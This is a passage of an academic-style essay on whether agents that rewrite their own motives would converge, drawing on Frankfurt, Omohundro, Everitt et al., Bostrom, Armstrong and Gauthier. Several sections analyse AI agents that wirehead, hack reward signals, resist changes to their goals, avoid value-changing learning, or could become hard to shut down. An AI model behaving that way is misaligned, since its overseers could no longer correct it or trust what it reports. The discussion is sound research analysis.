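# Which motivations would reflecting, self-modifying agents converge on?

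## The question and the terms it needs

In ethics, the question of motivational convergence is whether agents that examine and deliberately change their own motives would end up with the same ones, whatever they started with. An agent is anything that acts on motives, which includes people and perhaps animals and machines. An agent self-modifies when it deliberately changes its own motives, decision rules or instructions. People already do this a little, slowly and with poor tools, when they try to stop craving cigarettes or to be glad about a friend's promotion. The question is what would happen if an agent had good tools and kept using them.

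Suppose Ruth can strengthen or weaken each of her motives every evening: a wish for money, a dread of dentists, affection for her sister, a grudge against a former business partner, and near-indifference to strangers. She wakes with the new motives and can edit them again that evening. Which should she keep? Even removing the grudge is hard to judge, because she still holds it tonight and would count letting the partner off as a loss. If she removes it anyway, she won't miss it tomorrow, and if she strengthens it, she will be even gladder tomorrow that she did. Each edit changes the motives she uses to judge her edits, so she has no neutral standpoint from which to check them.

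### Wanting, and wanting to want

Some of Ruth's motives depend on others. She wants money because it keeps her out of debt and buys her time with her sister, but if asked why she wants that time, she may have no further reason to give. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A proxy is something the agent first wanted as a means to something else, or as a sign of it, as people want status because it seems to show that they do good work. A proxy can later become a final goal. A man who saved for his children's schooling may go on saving long after they have left home, because he now wants money for its own sake. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone wants a thing for itself or for what it brings. A better test is to ask whether Ruth would still want her bank balance to grow if she had security and free time for life regardless of it.

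Ruth also needs a view about her own wants before she can edit anything. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such views in 1971, and lecture notes from Pomona College lay out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and an agent's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves it to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is, more narrowly, a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition that the craving move him to act.

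Frankfurt's word for a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions is "wanton". He counts as wantons all non-human animals, young children and some adults. A wanton may be clever, and may feel two desires pulling against each other; it just has no preference about which of them prevails. Frankfurt describes addicts who all take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him and experiences it as a force other than his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. The wanton addict never considers the matter. Offered Ruth's editing kit, the unwilling addict would delete the craving, the willing addict would keep it, and the wanton would leave the kit in its box. (A shrewd wanton might notice that less fear of the police would get him more of the drug. Once he wants to be less afraid for that reason he has a second-order volition of sorts,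 but the craving itself never comes up for review.)

Second-order desires can themselves be questioned, though. The Pomona notes raise the questions of why anyone should stop at the second order, and whether it matters if a person's upbringing, which she did not control, brought her first- and second-order desires into agreement. Someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of ambition may want to be rid of hers, but might be freer if she followed it. Higher-order desires can also conflict with each other. The philosopher Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that the later ones take up this problem. In them, a person has the will she wants when she identifies wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order elements and not others. If Ruth's standards for judging her motives come from the same accidents of upbringing as the motives, two people raised differently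 could both revise carefully and move further apart instead of converging.

Idealisation is the usual response. It means imagining the agent with more knowledge, greater consistency and a better imagination, then asking what the agent would want. If Ruth's grudge rests on a false belief that her partner cheated her, a better-informed Ruth would drop it. Full-information theories of a person's good rely on this step. In *What is Constructivism?*, Sebo (2009) describes why idealisation appeals to constructivists, who hold that moral claims are true or false in virtue of what people value. They would rather not say that people should do whatever they now value, since some people value dreadful things. But Sebo adds that it is hard to specify the ideal conditions without already presupposing that knowledge, consistency or simplicity is worth having.

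The common defence is that nobody can be an agent without valuing these things. Sebo illustrates it with an argument from the philosopher Sharon Street. A woman believes she has a reason to eat tacos and has to go to a certain restaurant to get them, but insists that she has no reason to go there. On Street's view, she is failing to be a rational agent, not just making a mistake about her reasons. That seems right for means and ends, but it is much less clear for vividly imagining other people's pain, which some agents might not count as an improvement. If an idealisation includes that exercise and every agent comes out kinder, the kindness may be a result of including it.

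### Revision as a map

Let *m* be an agent's present motives, written as a list of weights, one for each thing it wants for its own sake. Let *F* be the map that takes *m* to the motives the agent would choose next. One revision gives *F*(*m*), two give *F*(*F*(*m*)), and so on.

A fixed point is a set of motives *m*\* for which *F*(*m*\*) = *m*\*. An agent with those motives would choose to keep them, whether or not other agents move towards them. A motivational attractor is a set of motives that agents with different starting motives move towards as they repeatedly revise themselves. Its basin of attraction consists of all starting motives from which revision leads to it. Complete convergence would be a single attractor whose basin contains every possible starting point.

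In a simpler case, the list has only one number, the weight *w* between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to money as a final goal. Suppose that at each revision the agent reflects that money is only a means and halves the weight, so that *F*(*w*) = *w*/2. A weight of 0.6 falls to 0.3, then 0.15, and is below 0.001 after ten revisions. If a second agent starts at 0.9, its weight also falls toward zero, and the difference between the two agents' weights halves at each revision. Every starting weight leads toward zero, so zero is an attractor whose basin is the whole range from 0 to 1.

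Suppose instead that the agent approves of whatever weight it has, so that *F*(*w*) = *w*. Then an agent at 0.6 stays there, as does another at 0.9, and the two never get any closer. Every weight is a fixed point, but none attracts other weights.

Under some other rules, the starting point decides the outcome. Suppose agents who love money enough come to see everything else in terms of price. At each revision, the weight they give to money moves halfway to 1 if it is above 0.5, halves if it is below 0.5, and stays the same if it is exactly 0.5. This rule has two attractors, 0 and 1, each with its own basin, and a fixed point at 0.5 that no neighbour approaches.

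| Rule of revision | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight | 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, towards 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, towards 0 |
| Keep the weight | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Above 0.5 go halfway to 1, below 0.5 halve | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, towards 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, towards 0 |

An observer who sees a single agent that has stopped changing can't tell which rule it follows. To find out, the observer has to start agents with different motivations, or slightly change the motivations of an agent that has settled and see whether they return.

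A motive has reflective stability when the agent holding it approves of keeping it. *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets a stricter condition: an agent is stable in some regard if, when it builds a successor or rewrites itself, it will *only* choose a design that thinks similarly in that regard. For example, an agent that cares solely about the number of paperclips will build only agents that care about the same thing. The stricter definition excludes an agent that is satisfied with any result above some threshold. Such an agent approves of building another like itself, but may equally approve of building one that pursues the best possible result, because it expects that one to clear the threshold too. It would be content to keep its motives, but it could still replace them. The entry also warns that "stable" does not mean "good", and the paperclip agent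 is fully stable.

The toy case stipulates the halving rule, which real agents might not follow. Two agents who both reduce their weight on money to zero agree only about money, since one may now care mainly about her sister and the other about revenge. Using a single map also assumes that agents revise by the same rule and that nothing else happens to them between revisions. Revision is path dependent when its end point depends on the order in which reflections, experiences or changes occur. In that case, identical twins who start with identical motives might end up with different ones.

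In the limiting case, an agent sets every weight to zero. It would then have no motive to change anything back, so it would be at a fixed point. Philosophers disagree about whether any agent could get there. Sebo reports that the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks an agent can fail to value anything, while Jean-Paul Sartre thought that everyone has to value something.

### Agreement on what, and among whom

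The interesting kind of convergence is agreement on final goals, the things agents value for their own sake. It is often confused with agreement on useful means, such as resources, survival and accurate information, which agents can share even when their final goals are very different. An agent that no longer values money for its own sake still collects its salary for what the money buys, and a nurse and an assassin both want to stay healthy. Agreement on means is easy to reach, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be.

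Even a shared final goal may determine very little about how agents act. Sebo reads Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir as holding that anyone who values anything must value freedom, and observes that valuing freedom is arguably compatible with lying, killing and stealing.

The claim also varies in strength, depending on which agents it covers. The widest version says that any agent that reasons well enough about its motives would arrive at the same ones. A single counterexample would refute it, and the paperclip agent is an obvious candidate, if it could reason well and still keep its motives. A more modest version covers only agents that can feel. Its defenders hold that an agent learns what is bad about pain by being in pain, so a paperclip machine that feels nothing is not a counterexample. Their argument rests on valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience. The narrowest version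 covers only humans, who have similar nervous systems and long, helpless childhoods, and might agree for those reasons alone. Support for a narrow version does not carry over to a wider one, so agreement among thousands of people, even after years of reflection, would not establish what a creature built differently would want.

Followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant have opposite expectations about whether reflection would make agents converge. In the Humean tradition, an agent can use reason to find the means to its ends but not to choose the ends, so the result of reflection depends on the values it starts with. Street says that an agent's reasons depend on its "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes her test case, an ideally coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering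 and therefore has reasons to torture people. Humeans allow that agents might agree, but they think nothing in the nature of reason guarantees it. Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that a reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Her roles, such as artist or citizen, may supply an answer, but they bind her only if she endorses them. When she confers value on anything, she treats her own rational capacity as a source of value, so she must value that capacity in herself and, to be consistent, in everyone else. On this view, proper reflection leads all agents to the same moral principles, although they may keep any other desires that survive the scrutiny.

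Critics reply to Korsgaard that the condition of a thing's having value need not itself be valuable. Even if her argument works, it concerns what an agent's values commit it to, while *F* concerns what the agent would actually choose. Korsgaard's own example of someone who fails as a rational agent is a Mafioso, who cannot justify his conduct on universal principles. He might modify his own motivations regularly for decades without ever noticing that failure.

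Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, seeks a position between the two camps. He agrees that on the Humean view a person who coherently doesn't care about pain on Tuesday, or about the suffering of others, has no reason to avoid that pain or ease that suffering. But he thinks the dispute has overlooked part of what drives people. His character Igor arrives at a museum and joins the queue without deliberating or even thinking of walking past it. Walden compares the norm Igor has absorbed to the grammar of a language, which could have been different but which no speaker can change just by deciding to. The norm is neither a requirement of reason nor a personal preference like a taste for Darjeeling. Another of his examples is the body, as when Igor reaches for his tea because he can't teleport it.

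If factors like these help determine which value judgments are correct for an agent, as Walden argues, creatures with similar bodies and societies could share reasons that pure reason doesn't supply. That would give some support to the claim about humans and perhaps a little to the claim about feeling agents. It also makes Ruth's evenings harder, because she can't turn down a norm she has never noticed she follows.

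The usual candidates for an attractor are avoiding pain, valuing happiness above the things that merely serve it, and helping others. Each needs a more precise definition. Wanting to avoid one's own pain is different from wanting nobody to be in pain. Valuing happiness above what serves it resembles the halving rule, in which the proxies shrink until only what they were for is left, but it adds the claim that this is happiness. Helping others might extend only to Ruth's sister, or as far as impartial concern, which gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as one's own.

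Four kinds of evidence bear on these candidates. Formal models derive where a stated rule of revision leads, which can amount to proof, but only for agents that fit the assumptions. Philosophers argue about whether a coherent agent could resist a candidate, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether a figure like the coherent Caligula is really conceivable. Studies of people can show which motives they would change and whether deliberation makes them converge, but only within one species. With language models, researchers can run the revision repeatedly from starting instructions they choose. However, these models learned from human writing, so any agreement among them may come from that writing.

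## Formal models of a lone agent that can rewrite its goals

The simplest case is a single agent with full access to its own goals and no other agents around it. Most people who have analysed this case expect the agent to leave its final goals alone. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument that later work builds on in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals, and editing a goal is one more action. After the edit, the agent would work for something else, so the old goal would probably be served less well. Because the agent still has only the old goal when it decides, it would see the edit as a mistake. Omohundro calls the resulting tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his Self-Aware Systems website, he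 calls the utility function (the agent's numerical ranking of outcomes) the "most precious part" of a system. A chess robot would resist being made to want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, made the same point with a thought experiment, which Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives in full. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he currently thinks that would be bad. For the same reason, a machine that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it kind, so the argument doesn't depend on Gandhi being good.

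People do sometimes want to stop caring about things. The forum post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* compares Gandhi with someone who has hay fever and has to care about pollen because she can't think straight while she is sneezing. She would gladly take a drug that let her stop caring. This is consistent with Gandhi's case, because she avoids pollen only to keep a clear head, and the drug does that more easily. Omohundro's argument therefore implies that self-editing agents will drop means easily and hold on to final goals. Ruth, with her nightly editing kit, can't always tell which of her motives are only means, like avoiding pollen.

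According to Arbital, any agent that chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its own code affects the world will want to keep its goals. But to succeed, it also needs skill at self-modification, or enough caution to leave its code alone until it has that skill.

### Three ways of scoring the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and looked for the conditions under which it fails. Time in their model runs in steps. At each step the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. The world then returns an observation. A utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible history of actions and observations. To value the future, the agent adds up these numbers,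 shrinking each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a steady 0.5 a step is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

A steady 1, the most any agent can get, is worth 10.

Before an agent that can edit itself does this sum, it needs to know which utility function will score the later steps and which policy (rule for choosing actions) will be in force. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle this:

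- A hedonistic agent scores each later step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The value of an action is E[*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π)].
- An ignorant agent scores everything with its present utility function, and predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in force whatever it edits. The value is E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ(π)].
- A realistic agent also scores everything with its present utility function, but predicts that its edited self will follow the edited policy. The value is E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ(πₜ₊₁)].

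Here E is the expected value, *u*ₜ the current utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁ the one the agent picks for the next step, π the current policy, πₜ₊₁ the policy the edit introduces, and *V* the value of everything after this step. The subscript on *V*ₜ means that this value is still measured with *u*ₜ. "Hedonistic" is only a label, since the model does not include feelings.

Suppose an agent submits chess moves through a text interface and earns 0.5 a step for middling play. It finds a bug that lets it type a command resetting its own utility function to return 1 whatever happens. Once it has done so it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose that it stops playing and earns nothing by its old standard. Counting from the first step after the edit, the three agents value their options like this:

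| Agent | Leave the utility function alone | Rewrite it to return 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the function that returns 1 is optimal for every hedonistic agent in every situation. Each term of the sum is then 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest any policy can reach. The result holds even if the agent correctly foresees how it will behave afterwards, because its new function will rate that behaviour at 1. In the worst outcome they describe, the rewritten agent cares only about surviving so that its perfect score continues, and could be hard to stop. In a milder one, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

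A theorem shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid rewriting itself, so it may wreck its own circuitry by accident.

The theorem for the realistic agent formalizes Gandhi's refusal. If the agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, then every later policy it adopts will also pick the best actions by that function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy picks the best actions, and a possible successor would do worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting that successor would lower the expected total utility, and the agent won't adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must therefore also pick the best actions, and the same argument applies at the next step.

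This leaves room for harmless edits. A realistic agent may switch to faster code, or to a utility function that differs from its own only over histories it will never reach. It would even be indifferent to running the "return 1" command if it could be sure of playing exactly as well afterwards. Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, and showed that it would then never modify itself. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and let the agent break ties in any way. Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and they note that this is also true of ignorant agents.

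The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent knows what each edit will do and can make any edit at any time. The second assumption deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers, so that the reassuring result also covers weaker agents. The agent's utility function can't refer to the edits themselves, which excludes an agent that simply wants to become a different sort of agent. Its observations can't depend on the edits either. This makes the agent a lone one by ruling out a neighbour who reads its goals and treats it better for having changed them.

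Everitt and colleagues also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they are defined as maximising it. It is harder to explain why an agent would be realistic in the first place. Skill at finding means doesn't explain it, because an agent needs a standard for judging futures before it can look for means to a good one. People seem to use their current values for some judgments about the future and their future values for others. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age usually wants her older self to enjoy whatever she likes by then, even if that is bowls instead of climbing, but she wouldn't want her older self to act on a liking for murder.

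### Before the change or after it

Wireheading is producing the reward signal directly instead of the outcomes it normally marks, as people do with drugs or could do with an electrode in the right part of the brain. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks why capable agents don't all end up this way. His answer is roughly that some agents judge an action by how good things will look afterward, while others judge it before acting, by the standards they hold at the time. He imagines two agents, each able to rewrite its code so that it always reports the highest possible reward. For the first, whose goal is to maximise reported reward, rewriting the code is the fastest and surest way to succeed. The second reasons that with faked rewards it would stop changing the outside world, which would be very bad by its current standards, so it refuses and takes care not to wirehead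 by accident.

This roughly matches the difference between the hedonistic and the realistic agent, but Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for an agent that tampers with the evidence or reward coming from its environment, which their theorems don't cover. A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives won't rewrite that utility function, but it might still hack the chessboard program so that the program reports wins. Evaluating before acting protects whatever goal the agent has, so an agent whose goal is the signal itself will pursue the signal. Tomasik's light-seeking robot, pressed against a bulb forever, is stuck in this way without having rewritten anything. An agent that also cares about other things has a reason to hold back, much as people who love their families might refuse a machine that would only convince them that their families were happy. Tomasik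 calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves, so wireheading may be more common than reasoning in advance suggests.

Hedonistic agents do converge, though the result looks like a malfunction. Under the map *F* from motives to revised motives, a hedonistic chess player, paperclip maker and saint can each move in a single revision to a utility function that returns the maximum, 1, for every history. Any function that gives the maximum to whatever actually happens would serve equally well, so the agents all end up fully satisfied but don't necessarily adopt the same function. The constant function ranks no history above another, so an agent that holds it has no reason to prefer happiness to misery, or helping a stranger to hurting one.

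Wireheading is therefore not evidence that reflecting agents come to value happiness. That would require the score to be something the agent feels, and the agent to want the feeling. Such an agent wouldn't need the hedonistic rule, because if Ruth tonight wants to feel good in future for its own sake, then editing herself to feel good scores well by tonight's standard.

### Goals that stay put

For a coherent realistic agent, almost every goal is a fixed point, at least as far as its behaviour goes, and no goal attracts the others. Suppose a fault gives the chess agent a slight liking for checkers. The agent now judges its options by the altered goal, and going back to pure chess would mean fewer games of checkers, so it keeps the altered goal. If a second fault changed its goal again, it would keep that one too. This is the "keep the weight" rule again, so reflection won't bring the goals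 of two realistic agents any closer together.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists four situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. Two involve other agents, who may trust it more for having certain goals or may simply care what its goals are. In the third, part of the agent's utility function takes a lot of resources to store and will almost never make a difference, so the agent may discard it. In the fourth, the agent has a preference about its own goals, such as wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion.

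Neither saving storage nor having preferences about their own goals would lead agents to converge on the same goals. An agent that trims its goals to save storage removes only what would hardly have affected its behaviour. The agent that wants to be compassionate moves towards compassion only because it started with that wish, and another agent could just as coherently start with a wish to be ruthless.

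### The orthogonality thesis

If coherent agents keep their goals, the range of goals they end up with depends on the range they start with. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns how wide that starting range could be. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that in principle an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

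This thesis is narrower than the claim that any goal is as reasonable as any other. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's version of the man who doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, and says only that the man could be excellent at planning. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp, and that grasping them may by itself motivate the agent to act on them. The thesis could still be true, because an agent might be flawless at finding means but lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or a full grasp of those facts.

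The concession makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful for deciding whether reflecting agents converge. Someone who believes in convergence can accept the thesis and reply that her claim was about agents that do have the other faculty. Bostrom leaves that faculty out because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system without it could still be very powerful.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong gives the thesis its longest defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he begins by saying that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function. Armstrong sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents with more or less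 any other final goal can exist. He says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

Armstrong's case starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer gives it. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine giving it some goal *G* and asking it to design a practical machine that pursues *G*. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some *G* even this designer would fail, that no course of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a motivated human society with vast resources and a million years couldn't build one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

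He then distinguishes two ways of being wrong about superintelligent machines. Under what he calls incompleteness, there might be large categories of goals that no machine people could build would have. Under what he calls convergence, all such machines might end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to happen even when designers know about it and try to prevent it, and those designers include self-improving machines that want to keep their goals. He also asks why goals that change unintentionally during self-improvement should become alike, when accidents and faulty programming would more naturally make them differ. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it began to feed the hungry.

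His neatest argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. An ordinary machine with goal *G* could ask the oracle what would follow from each possible action, then pick the one that best achieves *G*. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who says such an agent is impossible must say the same of oracles.

The argument is persuasive for agents defined by efficiency, but the oracle pair is not built to consider whether *G* is worth pursuing. AIXI is no better as a model of reflection, because its standard definition places it outside the world it acts on, so it has no self in that world to examine. Armstrong's defence is a strong argument against the broadest claim of convergence, that skill in reasoning about means and facts is enough to make agents' motivations converge. It does not establish what would happen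 to agents that feel pain or judge their own reasons inadequate.

### Agents that do not know what they want

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent has a utility function, so it does not cover agents without one. Many agents, including all humans, may lack one because their goals conflict, are too vague to rank the options, or are ones they are still working out.

Omohundro expects self-modifying systems to spell out their objectives, because later modifications probably won't preserve objectives that are only implicit in a tangle of circuits (quoted in the forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*). In *AGI-08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. A utility function would record the weights once the machine had them. But if nothing in it determines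 how much it wants each game, then 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 are both faithful summaries, and the machine will afterwards protect whichever it writes down. The same forum post quotes a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which an AI's values drift while it improves itself haphazardly, and whatever values it happens to have when it becomes able to modify itself reliably are then permanent.

Parts of one agent can also bargain. A reply to the forum post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes a woman, Alice, who is sometimes a werewolf, and whose two selves want a switch in opposite positions. Both would rather settle than keep flipping the switch back and forth forever. A settlement would be stable, but its terms would presumably depend on how strong each side was at the start. Another reply rejects this picture, arguing that real agents don't have separate, "true" goals waiting to be found.

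Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn if learning changes its utility function. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent may resist such changes more subtly, by avoiding questions whose answers would change its values or by phrasing them to get the answers its present values prefer.

The solution is to build the agent to treat its values as something it could be mistaken about, and to want whatever the right answer turns out to be. Learning then no longer threatens its goal. Agents like this can converge. Suppose one agent is 80 per cent confident that *A* is what it ought to value and 20 per cent confident that *B* is, and another has the reverse. Both see four pieces of evidence and agree that each is four times as likely if *B* is right. The first agent's odds on *A* fall from 4:1 to 1:64,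 and the second's from 1:4 to 1:1,024, so both now give *A* less than a 2 per cent chance.

The agents converged because they agreed beforehand on what counted as evidence about value. If one agent takes other people's suffering as evidence and the other takes only the number of paperclips, their views about value will diverge as they learn the same facts. A realistic agent would also protect its standard of evidence, just as the chess agent protects chess, because the standard is now part of its fixed goal.

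Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, thinks advanced AIs might converge on amending their values. He would call this a convergent behaviour rather than a convergent instrumental goal. He imagines a scenario in which nobody can feasibly build a highly intelligent machine with fixed final goals, and every practical machine is confused about its goals in roughly the way humans are. Such machines would have to work out what they want by something like philosophical reasoning, but they would not necessarily reach the same conclusions.

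An agent that only wants paperclips would not doubt that goal on learning that its makers had supplied it, though people sometimes argue that a clever machine would. The origin of its goals could trouble it only if it had a further goal, such as thinking for itself.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks this reply takes too much for granted. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that an agent's final goal always depends on its understanding of the world, first because this understanding determines what the goal means. For example, an agent with the goal of making paperclips might turn all the paper and all the people into small bent wires, and would then have to decide whether those wires still count as paperclips. He thinks more precise specifications only postpone the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that can turn out to be wrong. If an engineer today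 received instructions that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, the engineer would have to decide whether to follow what the writers believed or what they would have said had they known better.

Totschnig's second reason is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to serve, and is moot if it serves none. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He expects the agent to change its original goal whether values come from objective facts, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

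The point about meaning is persuasive, but the drift it describes has no particular direction, and Totschnig stresses that a superhuman machine's worldview might be stranger than any in human history. Followers of Hume will object to the point about validity. An agent can know that people regard unsupported goals as moot, and can predict perfectly which goals they will criticise, without being motivated to change its own. Defenders of goal preservation will add that a final goal, by definition, doesn't get its authority from a higher one. Even if Totschnig is right that goals would change, agents would have reason to end up with the same ones only if they shared a source of value, such as objective facts or the requirements of reason. If values come from each agent's own will, autonomous agents could adopt quite different values.

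In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) gives a less philosophical argument that an agent's goals can change. The claim that a rational agent never alters its utility function depends on the agent perfectly predicting what its actions will do, which is impossible because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal could therefore still change it by mistake. Dennis also shows how something like Totschnig's values might work in a program. A program with the higher goal of serving humanity could adopt the lower goal of making paperclips, then replace it once there were enough. Its behaviour would be flexible, but its top goal would stay fixed, and choosing a different top goal at the outset would produce a different agent.

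### Where small accidents lead

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that AIs would reflect on their goals and change themselves, but deny that this would lead them to adopt human values. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an agent uses its current preferences to choose its future ones, so preferences that start out alien will very likely end up alien. They compare this to human evolution, which in effect selected people for spreading their genes. When people reflect, they ask what they find beautiful or kind and change themselves accordingly, rather than deciding to devote their lives to donating sperm.

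This kind of scrutiny gives an agent a reason to correct a mistaken belief, but not necessarily a strange goal. If an AI keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to fix the fault, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions. Suppose it also wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines that goal, it finds that having it leads to enormous cheesecakes, which is what it wants. It also may not have the human feeling of boredom that might lead a person to give up such a goal.

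Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond the fixed-point theorem to consider agents whose goals are still unsettled. They expect tiny differences at the start of self-modification to lead to very different outcomes. This path dependence would make convergence unlikely even among machines of the same design. Curiosity is one of their examples. An AI might begin with an impulse to explore, then learn to calculate the value of information and delete the impulse as a crude substitute for the calculation. Humans have the impulse too, but they have grown fond of it and most would choose to keep it. Whether curiosity survives reflection therefore depends on whether the agent happens to like being curious, and Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is at risk in the same way.

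The human evidence they offer for path dependence is thin. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a particular thought on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt that the same thought would have come later, or mattered as much, if something had prevented it then. Nobody can test this. The reports also concern the parts of a person's outlook that vary most between people, and presumably none of these people traces a dislike of pain to a particular thought.

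## Models in which other agents reward some motives

The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals doesn't cover cases where other agents treat an agent differently because it changed its goals. Suppose Ruth wants a loan from Dev, a possible new business partner who is good at telling whether people care about keeping their word. She could earn far more with the loan than she would have to repay. But she cares only about money, and once she had the loan, she would rather keep the money than repay it. Dev can see this, so he won't lend to her. She may therefore end up with more money if she becomes someone who hates breaking promises, even though she would then repay Dev.

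An agent that acts honestly but keeps its other motives can fail to get the rewards of honesty if others respond to the motives themselves. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will destroy everything an agent values unless the scan shows a new utility function. Only changing the utility function will satisfy him. They argue that an agent should change its goals if and only if it expects to do better by its present goals after the change. That will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can see at least part of its utility function. An agent much stronger than everyone around it has little reason to care how they treat it, so it would probably leave its goals alone.

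Their argument therefore counts against only the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. They accept the weak reading, on which each pairing is possible in some environment.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out when a change like Ruth's would benefit the person making it. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) traces Gauthier's interest in the game to the Fool in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes's answer was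 a sovereign powerful enough to enforce agreements. Gauthier wanted an answer that would move a rational person to keep agreements without enforcement.

He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what best serves her own ends. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she recognises as another constrained maximiser, and otherwise defects.

Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation *u*″, mutual defection *u*′, and cooperating with a defector 0, where *u*″ is larger than *u*′. People can read each other's dispositions, but imperfectly. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one, and *r* the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

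A constrained maximiser meets one of her own kind with probability *r*, and then gets *u*″ if they recognise each other and *u*′ if they don't. Otherwise she meets a straightforward maximiser, who leaves her with 0 if he fools her and *u*′ if he doesn't. On average she gets

*r*[*pu*″ + (1 − *p*)*u*′] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u*′ = *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

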